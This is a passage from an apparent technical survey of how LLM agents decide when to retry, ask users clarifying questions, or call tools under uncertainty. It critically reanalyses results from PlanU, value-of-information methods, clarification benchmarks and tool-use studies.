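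The chain-of-thought results suggest that the comparison lacked a baseline that retries failed steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent never retries, even a perfect $n$-step plan succeeds with a probability of only $0.8^n$. GPT-4.1's scores lie just below that limit at two, four and six steps. Dividing each score by the limit gives a rough estimate of the fraction of its plans that were correct, and so of how often it would have succeeded if it had retried failed steps.

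| GPT-4.1 | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit without retries | 64.0% | 41.0% | 26.2% | 16.8% |
| Chain-of-thought, reported | 54.1% | 38.2% | 22.1% | 6.3% |
| Chain-of-thought with retries, estimated | 85% | 93% | 84% | 38% |
| PlanU, reported | 100% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 39.2% |

On this estimate, a loop that retries failed steps without searching would beat PlanU at four and six steps and nearly match it at eight. The estimate assumes that one failed step ruins the rest of the plan and that the agent can retry as often as it needs. Limiting the attempts would not change much, since a correct six-step plan still succeeds 97% of the time with ten attempts. The same calculation for Mistral-7B gives about 50% at six steps and 0% at eight, compared with 55.9% and 21.7% for PlanU. So search seems to help a weak model that cannot write a correct long plan, but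 for a stronger model the main benefit may come from retrying.

The kitchen and household tests have the same weakness, because every unreliable step is necessary and the agent never has to weigh a risky action against a safer one. In Overcooked, an agent prepares a salad on a small grid, and chopping fails 20% of the time, leaving everything unchanged. PlanU earned the highest return on both recipes and was the only method to complete the harder one, a tomato and lettuce salad. In VirtualHome, an agent either heats a pancake in a microwave that fails to open half the time, or brings snacks to the sofa and turns on the television. The second task requires some planning because the agent has only two hands and must put something down before it can operate the television. PlanU learned this task faster than the other methods. The tests cover only four tasks, each run with five random seeds,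 so they are weak evidence of how PlanU would do on a wider range of chores.

### Travel and shopping

Failures have more serious effects in TravelPlanner, where the agent must plan an itinerary with transport, meals and accommodation. The PlanU paper adds random delays based on real statistics, in which about 81% of flights are on time. A delay can invalidate everything that follows in the itinerary, so an earlier flight or a longer connection can be worth the inconvenience, which is the kind of trade-off expected utility is meant for.

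| Method | Core parts of the trip completed | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| RAP | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| LATS | 23.4% | 8.9% |
| PlanU | 37.8% | 22.2% |

The improvement over LATS is substantial, but the test has only 45 tasks, so a 14-point difference in completion amounts to six or seven of them. PlanU still violated most of the constraints.

In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that meets the user's requirements, and a click fails if the page takes longer than ten seconds to respond. PlanU succeeded on five of ten tasks, LATS on three, RAP on two and chain-of-thought on one. Even if PlanU and LATS each succeeded on 40% of such tasks in the long run, their scores on ten tasks would differ by at least two about half the time. The average reward, which gives credit for meeting some of the requirements, was 0.73 for PlanU and 0.57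 for LATS.

### Which parts of PlanU help

The researchers tested PlanU with a single mean in place of the quantiles and, separately, with UCT's bonus in place of the novelty bonus. Neither reduced version found the best sequence of actions for the tomato and lettuce salad. Both found it for the snack task, but they needed more trials than the full version. PlanU's success rate fell as actions failed more often, both with and without quantiles, but it was higher with quantiles at each failure rate. Using 41 or 61 quantiles instead of 51 made little difference.

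Adding the novelty bonus to RAP-D lowered the return on the tomato salad task and raised it on the tomato and lettuce salad task. The bonus therefore does not reliably improve other search methods, and the evidence that it helps PlanU comes from a few tasks.

PlanU was robust to model uncertainty. The researchers shuffled the prompt's sentences, added irrelevant details such as a dish the agent had cooked earlier that day, and raised the randomness of the model's output. These changes slowed the search slightly, but it still succeeded. This is unsurprising because the model's token probabilities only set the starting values, which rewards from the environment then correct.

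PlanU requires a lot of computation. On the tomato and lettuce salad task, it queried the model about 1,390 times, compared with 150 for chain-of-thought. It used about 26 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, but only about a third as many as RAP. The researchers also expect PlanU to struggle when there are many possible actions, because it could not try enough of them in a reasonable time. A travel assistant, for example, has many possible actions because it can choose any flight, date and hotel.

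### Actions that cannot be undone

PlanU learns the value of an action by taking it repeatedly in the environment and observing the results. This works in a simulated kitchen, which can be reset after every attempt, but an assistant cannot repeatedly buy a non-refundable ticket to learn what usually happens. LATS similarly requires the agent to be able to return to earlier situations.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions by whether an agent can reverse their effects. Searching for fares changes nothing. Buying a refundable ticket has an effect that the agent can make up for by cancelling. Buying a non-refundable ticket is irreversible. The agent can always erase its own notes on a failed attempt, but this does not recover the money spent on the ticket.

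Going back is difficult even on an ordinary website. *WebOperator* (2025) notes that actions which change stored data may be impossible to undo, and that earlier tree searches returned to a situation by resetting the site and repeating every action that had led to it. If actions can fail, repeating them may lead to a different situation. When five actions each work 80% of the time, all five succeed on only 33% of attempts. WebOperator first tries the return in a second browser tab, so that a failed attempt does not disturb the main one. This helps with navigation, but a payment made in the second tab would still go through.

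Retrying could cause harm outside these benchmarks. In Blocksworld, the agent can see that an action has failed and that nothing has changed. But when an airline's payment page times out, the airline may have charged the card anyway, and retrying could buy a second ticket. An agent that had learned only from harmless failures would have no reason to check whether the first payment went through before trying again.

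A developer can run the search in a simulator instead, but the values are then only as accurate as the simulator's failure rates. Rare disasters are easy to miss. If an action goes badly wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 trials in an accurate simulator will include no such case. Neither the mean nor the average of the worst results can then reflect the danger, because the search has stored no example of it. The agent needs an estimate of the probability of disaster from a source other than its own trials.

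### Planning from an explicit belief

Other recent systems plan from a belief about what the agent cannot see. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses household robots that receive ambiguous instructions and do not know where things are. A language model suggests hypotheses about where objects are and what the person wants. The system keeps a probability distribution over these hypotheses, updates it as the robot observes more, and uses a separate planner to choose actions. Unlike PlanU, it represents uncertainty about the user's goal as well as about the world.

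*Belief-State Engine* (2026) also adds an explicit belief to a language-model agent. For comparison, its tests include an agent with the same model and settings that summarises its beliefs in ordinary language after each step. This can separate the benefit of numerical probabilities from the benefit of tracking beliefs at all.

Neither system is a replication of *PlanU*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, and no one appears to have independently repeated its experiments so far. Planning from a belief reduces the need to try actions in the real world, but it brings back the problem that PlanU avoids. If the language model's hypotheses omit something important or give it the wrong probability, the planner can choose badly even when its calculations are correct.

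## Asking the user when the answer is worth the interruption

An assistant that doesn't know whether the traveller's dates will hold can ask her, but the question takes up her time, and an assistant that asks about everything saves her little work. In decision theory, the burden of a question should be no greater than the value of information. This value is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing, without subtracting the burden of learning it.

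### What an answer is worth

In the original ticket table, the dates hold with a probability of 0.7, and the assistant can achieve an expected utility of at most 7 without asking. Suppose the traveller knows whether her dates will hold. With a probability of 0.7 she replies that they will, and the assistant buys the non-refundable ticket, which has a utility of 10. Otherwise it buys the refundable one, which has a utility of 6. Leaving aside the interruption, the expected utility of asking is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. This is 1.8 more than without asking, so the assistant should ask if the interruption lowers the traveller's utility by less than that.

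For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, the general formula is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

where $EU(a \mid y)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ once the agent has updated its beliefs on the answer.

An answer that cannot change the agent's choice is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the traveller will bring a suitcase. Airline A's fare includes a suitcase and is lower than airline B's fare without one, and the flights are otherwise the same. The assistant should book airline A either way. If it asked whenever its confidence about the state was low, it would ask here, because 50% is the lowest confidence it can have in the likelier of two possibilities.

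Equal confidence can also call for different behaviour. Suppose asking about the dates lowers utility by 1. If the assistant is 80% sure that the dates will hold, the answer is worth 1.2, because it has a 20% chance of saving her from a wasted fare and raising the result from 0 to 6. If the assistant is 80% sure that the dates will change, it would buy the refundable ticket without asking. The answer then has a 20% chance of raising the result from 6 to 10, which is worth 0.8, so the assistant should ask only in the first case. The answer is worth the most, 2.4, when the dates have a 60% chance of holding, because the two tickets then have equal expected utility.

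### An algorithm for asking or committing

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this formula with a language model supplying the beliefs. At each turn the agent goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a probability for each thing the user might want, or each condition a patient might have.
2. It generates a few closed questions, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. The prompts for the guessing games ask for five.
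3. For each question, it predicts the answer that would follow from each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the beliefs gives the probability of each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the beliefs again. The agent then calculates the expected utility of the best action under the new beliefs.
5. The agent averages these results over the answers, and subtracts the expected utility of acting now and the cost of the question. It asks the question with the highest net value, or commits to an action if no question has a positive one.

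Once the user actually answers, the process repeats, up to a maximum number of questions. Evaluating five yes-or-no questions requires ten new sets of beliefs per turn, so the method uses far more computation than comparing one confidence score with a cut-off.

Step 4 differs from the textbook calculation. Under the rules of probability, the beliefs after each possible answer must average out to the belief before the question. A language model's estimates may not average out this way if it makes each set separately. Suppose the assistant considers asking whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, which has no bearing on her dates. If the model raises its estimate of the chance that the dates hold from 0.7 to 0.8 after either imagined answer, the formula gives this useless question a value of 1.

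### What the tests show

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both now several generations old, on four tasks:

- Animal guessing: the agent plays 20 Questions with a list of 100 animals, and a correct guess is worth 1.
- Diagnosis: the agent identifies one of 15 conditions, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis is worth 10.
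- Flight choice: the agent sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new ones the user will prefer.
- Ambiguous WebShop: the agent shops from requests that lack details such as size or colour. GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1 against the intended product.

The baselines asked no questions, asked a fixed number, let the model decide when to stop, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a cut-off. The table compares the method with the best baseline in each case. The first two tasks share a single score, which matches the total score from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus a penalty for the questions asked.

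| Task | Cost per question | GPT-4.1: method | GPT-4.1: best baseline | Gemini: method | Gemini: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flight choice | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flight choice | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| WebShop | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
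| WebShop | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, but doesn't list the 20. The method falls short in three of the twelve comparisons above, and in two more at higher costs in a separate test. The two WebShop shortfalls are tiny and may be due to chance, since the tables give no measure of statistical error.

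The method's clearest success is in choosing flights. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 for asking, it asked 1.5 questions on average and earned the same reward before penalties (0.36) as asking four questions every time.

One of the paper's main comparisons, from the top row of the table, is between the value-of-information method, which scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold, 0.90, which scored 11.49. Asking the maximum number of questions every time scored 14.40, higher than both. In the animal game, the threshold stopped the questions after 8.5 on average, and 59% of guesses were correct. The value-of-information method asked 11.8 questions on average and got 76% right, while asking all 20 got 87% right. On diagnosis, ten fixed questions matched the method's 78%. Asking more questions improves the score when each one reduces it so little, and the published table includes no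 threshold above 0.90, so the comparison mainly shows that 0.90 was too low.

The claimed gain of "up to 1.36 utility points" comes from a test of Gemini on animals and diagnosis at five costs. At a cost of 0.05, the method scored 5.01 and the best baseline, five fixed questions, scored 3.65. The full results give 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, tasks and cost, a gain of only 0.26, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It describes 1.36 as a gain in "high-cost settings", although 0.05 is the middle of the five costs. At 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and the best baseline scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would, on average, do at least as well by this rule as by asking nothing, so unless the loss was bad luck, Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help.

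A worked example in the paper shows the method's intended advantage over a fixed confidence cut-off. In both games, each question reduces utility by 0.05. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions, when it was 55% confident, and guessed correctly. A 90% cut-off would have kept it asking until the seventeenth question. In the diagnosis game, the same cut-off would have stopped it after nine questions with the wrong condition. Because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, the agent continued to the thirteenth question and changed its answer.

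### The numbers somebody still has to choose

Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it doesn't need a confidence threshold tuned for each task. But the experimenters still set the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a correct diagnosis is worth 200 questions and a correct animal guess is worth 20. Nobody asked patients or players whether they would accept those trade-offs. The developer also supplies the list of possibilities, the number of candidate questions and the maximum length of the conversation.

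These numbers have an advantage over a cut-off because they describe the user's interests. A developer can ask users how much an interruption bothers them before the agent handles any cases, whereas finding a good cut-off takes trial runs. The comparison also favored the baselines in one respect, because the researchers chose each baseline's best setting using the same results they reported.

Some of the benefit comes from knowing the stakes. The shared score applies one setting of a baseline to both the animal game and the diagnosis, but a developer who knew that diagnoses matter more could set a separate rule for each. In GPT-4.1's results at a cost of 0.05, a confidence cut-off of 0.70 for animals and ten fixed questions for diagnoses would score 8.96, compared with 9.07 for the method. The developer would have to find both settings by trial.

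### Looking one question ahead

The algorithm calculates the value of each question as if the agent had to act immediately after the answer, so it misses questions that are useful only together. Suppose the traveller's dates hold only if her manager approves the leave and her friend can host her, each with an independent probability of 0.5. The probability that the dates hold is 0.25, so the refundable ticket, worth 6, is the better choice. If the assistant asks only about the manager and hears "yes", the probability rises to 0.5, still below the break-even point of 0.6. The same is true if it asks only about the friend. Each question therefore has no value by itself, and the assistant buys the refundable ticket without asking either.

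Knowing both answers is worth 1, because the assistant has a 0.25 chance of being able to buy the ticket worth 10 instead of the one worth 6. If each question lowers utility by 0.3, the assistant should ask about the manager first and ask the second question only if the answer is "yes". The questions then lower expected utility by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which leaves a net gain of 0.55. Finding this plan requires a search over sequences of questions, and the number of sequences grows quickly.

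Guessing an animal has the same structure. With 100 equally likely animals, a blind guess is right 1% of the time. A question that halves the list raises this to 2%, so its value is 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, an agent that correctly calculates the value of asking one question would guess immediately. Yet seven questions that each halve the list would identify the animal, for a net result of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

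GPT-4.1 nevertheless asked 11.5 questions per game at this cost and got 74% of the animals right. In the paper's worked example, the estimated value of the first question was 0.26, far more than the formula gives if the animals start out equally likely. Overestimating the value of the next answer probably made up for ignoring the value of later ones. These errors don't always cancel out. Gemini asked 4.2 questions per game at the same cost and got 15% right, compared with 1% when it asked nothing, so its questions cost 0.21 per game for a gain of 0.14.

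### Answers from simulated users

The value of a question also depends on whether the user can answer it, so an agent that considers only clear answers will ask too often. If there is an even chance that the traveller doesn't know her dates yet, asking about them is worth 0.9 instead of 1.8.

Tests with simulated users can hide this problem because what the user wants is fixed in advance, while a real traveller might discover what she wants only when she sees the fares. In the flight test of Dong and colleagues, the user is a fixed reward function over eight features of a flight, such as price and number of stops. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model as the user. The model is given the intended meaning of an ambiguous question and some background, with instructions to answer in one sentence from that information alone.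 If the background doesn't contain an answer, the simulated user dismisses the question as irrelevant.

Simulated users also don't get annoyed. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and list this as a limitation. A tenth question in a row may bother a person more than the first, and a question during a meeting may bother them more than one in the evening. The formula can account for these differences, but somebody would have to measure them.

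### Asking when the answer cannot matter

An agent can sometimes tell that a question isn't worth asking without estimating probabilities. If one action is best whatever the answer, it can act without asking. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test whether models recognise such cases. Their tasks involve allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment and matching two groups of people. A solver finds the best actions under each possibility the task leaves open. The model should act if some action is best under all of them, and ask if no action is. If the requirements rule out every option, it should propose the smallest permitted change, such as a higher rent limit.

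In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the rule is to choose the apartment whose worst ranking is best.

| Apartment | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

One version of the task hides whether Resident 1 prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it without asking. Another version hides the order of apartments 1 and 2. If Resident 1 ranks apartment 1 last, apartment 2 wins, so the model has to ask. The two prompts look almost the same, and a model that asks whenever a preference is missing will ask in both, though only the second requires it.

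The main test has 4,320 tasks, and acting is correct in half of them.

| Model | Correct decisions | Errors when it should act (of 2,160) | Errors when it should ask or propose a change (of 2,160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 303 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 244 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 468 | 83 |

Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's errors, and most of the other models' errors, came from intervening when the model already had enough information to act. In one scheduling task, Claude Sonnet 5 asked a participant to compare the third and fourth time slots. That comparison was missing, but the second slot was among the best choices whatever the participant answered.

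This is the opposite of the pattern in AgentAbstain, where agents were much better at acting than at holding back. The difference may be due to how visible the problem is, since Li and colleagues' prompts state what is missing and list asking as an option, while many agents in AgentAbstain had to notice a problem partway through a task. A model could easily make both errors, asking about gaps pointed out to it and overlooking the ones it has to find.

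Prompt wording made a large difference. On 2,160 of the tasks, precisely describing the required answer format raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of correct decisions from 85.7% to 90.6%. Also asking for evidence, such as the best action under each possibility, raised it to 94.2%. The same two changes raised GPT-6 Astra's share from 92.6% to 94.6% and then to 97.6%. The request for evidence may have helped because it makes the model write out part of a decision table. Merely reminding models that they could ask or propose a change had little effect.

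The benchmark tests only whether an answer could change the best action. It counts a question as necessary even if a wrong guess would barely affect the user, and it doesn't penalize asking. A model with a perfect score could still interrupt people for trivial gains.

### Separating an unclear request from a doubtful action

An agent's confidence can be low because the request is vague or because the task is hard, and asking the user helps mainly when the request is vague. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model write down at every step its confidence that the next action will make progress and, separately, its uncertainty about the request. An uncertainty of 0 means that the user has specified everything, 0.5 that at least one choice remains open, and 1 that critical details are missing. If the uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent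 must ask for clarification.

This rule uses a threshold instead of utilities, though the prompt indirectly accounts for the user's interests by having the model consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option.

Matsnev tested five models on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld, with 100 tasks for each model and method. Half of the tasks lacked details, such as a product's colour or the object to move. If the agent asked about a missing detail, it received the full request and continued. The first comparison method used a single confidence score at each step, and the second also kept past scores and explanations in the agent's context. The table averages the published results over the five models. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about, and a perfect score is 1.

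| Method | WebShop: F1 | WebShop: tasks completed | ALFWorld: F1 | ALFWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 10.0% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| One score, kept in context | 0.21 | 7.9% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Two separate scores | 0.46 | 10.3% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

Separating the scores clearly improved the decision to ask. However, an agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of about 0.67, because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss none. The two-score method did no better than that on ALFWorld and was well below it on WebShop. The models also differed greatly. On WebShop, GLM-4.7 asked a question for about 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 for about 11%.

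Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. Matsnev reports that average success over five test sets fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, and suggests that the extra instructions use up reasoning the model needs for the task itself. With about 2,500 runs per method, the drop could be due to chance.

The best cut-off also depended on the model. On ALFWorld, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.71 to 0.88 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.74 to 0.07.

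These tests reward an agent for noticing that a request is incomplete, whether or not the missing detail matters. If the shop has only one suitable shirt, asking about its colour wastes the user's time but still counts as correct. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) proposes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that directly measures whether a missing detail matters. A simulated operator holds facts that the agent lacks, and a solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if a fact stayed hidden. Some of these facts leave the best plan unchanged, so the benchmark can identify an agent that asks about everything it doesn't know.

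## Calling a tool when the expected gain exceeds the cost

An assistant can also resolve uncertainty without asking the user, by searching the web or running a calculator. A call takes time and often money, and the result may be irrelevant or wrong. The assistant therefore has to estimate whether a call would improve its answer enough to justify the time and money.

### Need, gain and a limited number of calls

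Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide this decision into need, utility and affordability. A model needs help with a task if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The utility of a call is the score with the tool minus the score without it:

$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{alone}}(x)$$

If the score measures how good an answer is for the user, the score with the tool minus the score without it is a difference between two utilities. "Gain" is a clearer name for this difference than "affordability", which concerns how to use a limited number of calls. When calls are limited, it is best to make those with the largest positive gains. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the gain cannot exceed $1 - s_{\text{alone}}$, where $s_{\text{alone}}$ is the score without the tool.

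Suppose the traveller sends the assistant five questions, an acceptable score is 0.9, and the assistant can afford two searches.

| Question | Score alone | Score with search | Gain | Needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Portugal? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| What is a layover? | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | No |
| What does this airline charge for a suitcase? | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Do I need a visa? | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
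| When does the village museum open? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

Without searching, the assistant averages 0.56. Searching for everything raises the average to 0.68, even though the results for "layover" include a film of that name and make the answer worse. Making only the best two searches, for the suitcase charge and the visa, raises it to 0.76. An assistant that searched for the two questions it was worst at would look up the suitcase charge and the museum's hours, and would average only 0.70 because the museum's hours are not online.

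If each call has a price instead, the agent should make every call whose expected gain exceeds that price. For questions with a right answer, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) derives a condition that matches Shaikh's rule for a helper who may be wrong, with the tool as the helper. If a search costs a twentieth of what a right answer is worth, the agent should search only when doing so raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

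An agent that makes many calls in one task needs a separate measure of gain for each. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a call's gain as the chance of solving the task given all calls up to and including that one, minus the chance given only the earlier calls. A developer can measure this by restarting the agent many times from just before the call and from just after it. Having another model compare the records up to those two points and judge whether the call was useful takes less compute, but it gives only the sign of the gain, and comparing the gain with the call's price requires its size.

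### Answering every question three ways

Wu and colleagues measured gains by having models answer the same questions with the tool barred, with the tool forced, and with the choice left to the model. They tested GPT-5.5 and six open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, on six tasks:

- Entity (web search): write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places or things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations.
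- InVivoQuery (web search): answer 500 questions based on requests from real users.
- BFCL (web search): answer 314 short factual questions from a benchmark of tool use.
- GSM-Hard (calculator): solve 1,319 word problems with large numbers.
- Multiplication (calculator): multiply between two and seven numbers, 1,000 times.
- Large-digit multiplication (calculator): square 1,000 numbers of up to 40 digits.

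On Entity and InVivoQuery, GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share it judged correct. The other tasks have a definite right answer. The table shows the average scores on Entity, with the share of questions searched in brackets. The last column uses the better of the search-barred and search-forced answers for each question.

| Model | Search barred | Search forced | Model's choice | Hindsight optimum |
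|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Search hardly changed GPT-5.5's average score. It could add 15 points to GPT-OSS-120B's score, but the model gained only 11 when it chose when to search, because it searched for too few entities. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither model's use of search varied by question.

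For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues also grouped the scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (at least 0.9). They counted a model as needing help when its unaided score was below 0.9.

| Score without search | Moved up a group | Stayed | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (350 entities) | 154 | 188 | 8 |
| High (150 entities) | 0 | 102 | 48 |

When the model needed help, search improved 44% of its answers and rarely did harm. When the model did not need help, search made 32% of its answers worse. For example, when asked about "Sky Blue" without search, the model described the colour and scored 1. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, wrote about football and scored 0.58. Some of the 48 losses may be due to chance, since an answer that starts in the top group can only stay there or fall.

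The scoring may also favour search. GPT-4o had to mark a claim false when uncertain, so a true claim from the model's memory could lose credit if no web page confirmed it. Human annotators agreed with 92% to nearly 100% of GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers, but Wu and colleagues treat this as a limited check because almost all the annotators' labels were the same.

Unnecessary calls also lowered scores on other tasks. On BFCL, forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. On GSM-Hard, forcing the calculator lowered the score of all six open models, even though the calculator's arithmetic is always correct. Llama-3.2-3B gained 10 correct answers and lost 219 because it could not integrate the calculator into its reasoning. When it could choose, it still used the calculator on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02 instead of 0.18. By contrast, using a tool raised Gemma-3-27B's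 score on squaring large numbers from 1% to 100%. The gain from a tool therefore depends on the model and the task as well as on the tool.

The models sometimes made good choices about when to search. On InVivoQuery, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with forced search, and 0.57 when it chose whether to search.

### Why the hindsight score is out of reach

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 by its own choice and 0.94 under the hindsight optimum, so better decisions could add at most 9 points. Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight optimum as an upper bound rather than a deployable policy because it selects an answer after both answers have been scored, whereas an agent has to decide before it sees either.

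The bound can be far too high when answers vary by chance. Suppose each answer, with or without search, independently has a 50% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Any rule that decides in advance whether to search will average 0.5, while taking the better of the two answers averages 0.75.

Averaged over all 500 entities, the questions where search helped added 0.09 to GPT-5.5's score, and those where it hurt took away 0.08. Some of this may be chance, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its output vary, and random variation between two runs would also produce gains and losses of nearly equal size. Running it twice without search and taking the better answer each time would show how much of the 0.09 gain is chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, search added 0.20 and took away 0.05, so most of its gain is probably real. It and the other open models also ran at a setting that removes most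 of the randomness.

The same problem affects the tests with a budget. Wu and colleagues gave each model $10,000 and varied the price of a search, so that the money would cover between 1% and 100% of the questions. They counted each model's searches in order until the money ran out, then compared the result with the best possible set of searches. Choosing that set requires seeing all 500 questions, but the model saw them one at a time and could not know whether a search would help more on a later question. A fairer standard would be an agent that searches whenever the expected gain exceeds a fixed level, chosen so that the budget lasts.

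Most models also made more calls than their budget allowed, even when the prompt stated how many they had left. When the prompt gave only the price, the budget and the number of calls so far, no model stayed within budget, although calculating how many calls were left takes one division and one subtraction.

### Predicting need and predicting gain

A model may contain information about its own knowledge that it does not express when asked. To look for this information, Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. A hidden state is the list of numbers inside a model after it has read the prompt. One kind of classifier predicted whether the model needed help, and another predicted whether a tool call would improve the score. In a variant of the second kind, the model also read a description of the tool.

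The table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over the six models. As before, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Need | Gain | Gain, with tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| InVivoQuery | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BFCL | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In most cases, the need classifier was more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help, especially for the smaller models. The model's statements also changed with the wording of the question. Gain was harder to predict than need, although the difference on BFCL was small. Wu and colleagues explain that need depends only on the model and the task, while gain also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. Describing the tool did not help, because a description of a search engine does not reveal what it will find.

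Individual results varied widely around these averages. On Entity, the AUROC for need was 0.80 for one Qwen model but 0.55, indistinguishable from guessing, for Mistral.

With enough budget to search for 40% of the entities, using the need classifier to choose which ones to search for raised the open models' scores by about 3 points on average. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.71 with the classifier's choices and 0.67 with its own first calls. Searching for a random 40% would have given it about 0.68, so its own choices were no better than chance. On InVivoQuery, the classifier did not improve scores on average. The classifier also had an advantage over the models because it ranked all the questions before any calls were made.

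Without a budget, the classifier never beat forced search on Entity, but for every model it came within 4 points while making 11% to 32% fewer calls.

Calling a tool based on need alone can lower an agent's score. On GSM-Hard, Mistral scored 0.51 when it decided for itself when to use the calculator, which it did on 5% of the problems. When the classifier decided, Mistral used the calculator on 43% of the problems and its score fell to 0.43. These problems were probably hard for Mistral, but the calculator did not help it solve them.

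The rule for calling a tool uses two probabilities, the chance of a right answer without the tool and the chance with it. A confidence score estimates only the first, but a high score can still rule out a call. If the assistant's calibrated confidence is 0.97, a search can raise the chance of a right answer by at most 0.03, so a search that lowers utility by 0.05 is never worth making. Low confidence alone cannot justify a call, as the museum question shows.

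Any method that chooses tool calls by expected gain must estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly after the call, as well as without it. The value-of-information calculation for questions to the user has the same requirement. A developer could use past records to estimate how often search leads to a right answer for each type of question. These averages would distinguish questions about visa rules from questions about museum hours, but they could not identify a particular visa question for which the search results are misleading. The evidence from hidden states suggests that current methods often cannot do so either.

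### Blocking calls that are unlikely to help

A separate program can review each call just before it runs. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that answer questions about images and can use six tools, for instance to read text, detect objects or estimate depth. The program reads the proposed call and the record of the agent's work so far, then either allows the call or skips it and notifies the agent.

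To see how useful the calls were, the researchers asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The agent was based on Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that processes images and text. Only 11.8% of calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The other 78.3% did not change the answer, though some may have helped later.

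An agent can rely on a tool too much. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed a model images containing a certain object, along with a false tool report that nothing had been detected. The model gave an average probability of 0.14 that the object was visible, compared with 0.99 when the report was correct. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the average only to 0.46. These results are a reason to stop misleading tool reports before they reach the agent.

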